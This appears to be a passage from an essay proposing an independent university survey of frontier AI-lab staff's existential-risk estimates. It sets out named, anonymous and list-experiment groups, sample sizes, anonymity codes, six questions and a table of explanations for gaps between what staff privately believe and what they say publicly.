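A university that takes no money from AI companies or campaign groups should run the survey. It would invite research, safety and policy staff at several frontier labs and aim for 1,200 replies, about the number of people who signed the July statement. It would randomly assign a third of the staff to answer under their own names, a third to answer anonymously, and a third to answer the most sensitive question through two lists. With 400 people in each group, the survey could reliably detect a difference of about 9 points between named and anonymous answers.

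MIRI has too few staff to split into named and anonymous groups, so they should all answer anonymously, and the university should report their results together with those of similar nonprofits. Even if 100 of the British institute's technical staff replied, comparing 50 named and 50 anonymous people could reliably detect only a gap of about 24 percentage points or more, so its staff should all answer anonymously too.

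Bursztyn and colleagues kept names separate from answers. The local survey company held the contact list, and the researchers saw only the last three digits of each phone number. They could still match most people's answers months later, although 12 pairs of men in the same session had the same digits. A lab with thousands of employees would need longer codes, which people could choose themselves.

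The questions would be:

1. What is the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100?
2. Should your employer abandon its present strategy? (This is the question for the lists.)
3. How do you think your colleagues will answer questions 1 and 2?
4. What answer to question 1 would you give a reporter?
5. Have you seen unpublished evidence that changed your estimate?
6. Roughly when did you join, and how large is your unvested stake?

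Only anonymous respondents would get the last three questions. The difference between their answers to questions 1 and 4 directly estimates their expression gap. Question 2 works for both alarmed and reassuring employers, since doubters at MIRI and at a lab would both answer yes.

| Explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Speech rules | Named and anonymous staff answer alike and refuse equally often, and the lists agree |
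| Selection | New recruits give similar estimates whichever employer they join |
| Socialization | Long-serving staff are no closer to the house view than new recruits |
| Motivated reasoning | People with large unvested stakes support the strategy no more than similar colleagues with small ones |
| Shared evidence | People who have seen unpublished evidence give the same estimates as those who haven't |
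| Staff influence | Most staff who were there before the present strategy want to abandon it |

Comparing recruits with long-serving staff can mislead because some people leave, so the university should survey the same people again. Before publishing the results, it could tell a random half of the anonymous respondents how many colleagues share their view, then ask all of the anonymous respondents whether they would now put their names to their answers. If doubters who saw the figures were much more willing to do so than doubters who didn't, some had probably kept quiet because they thought they were alone.
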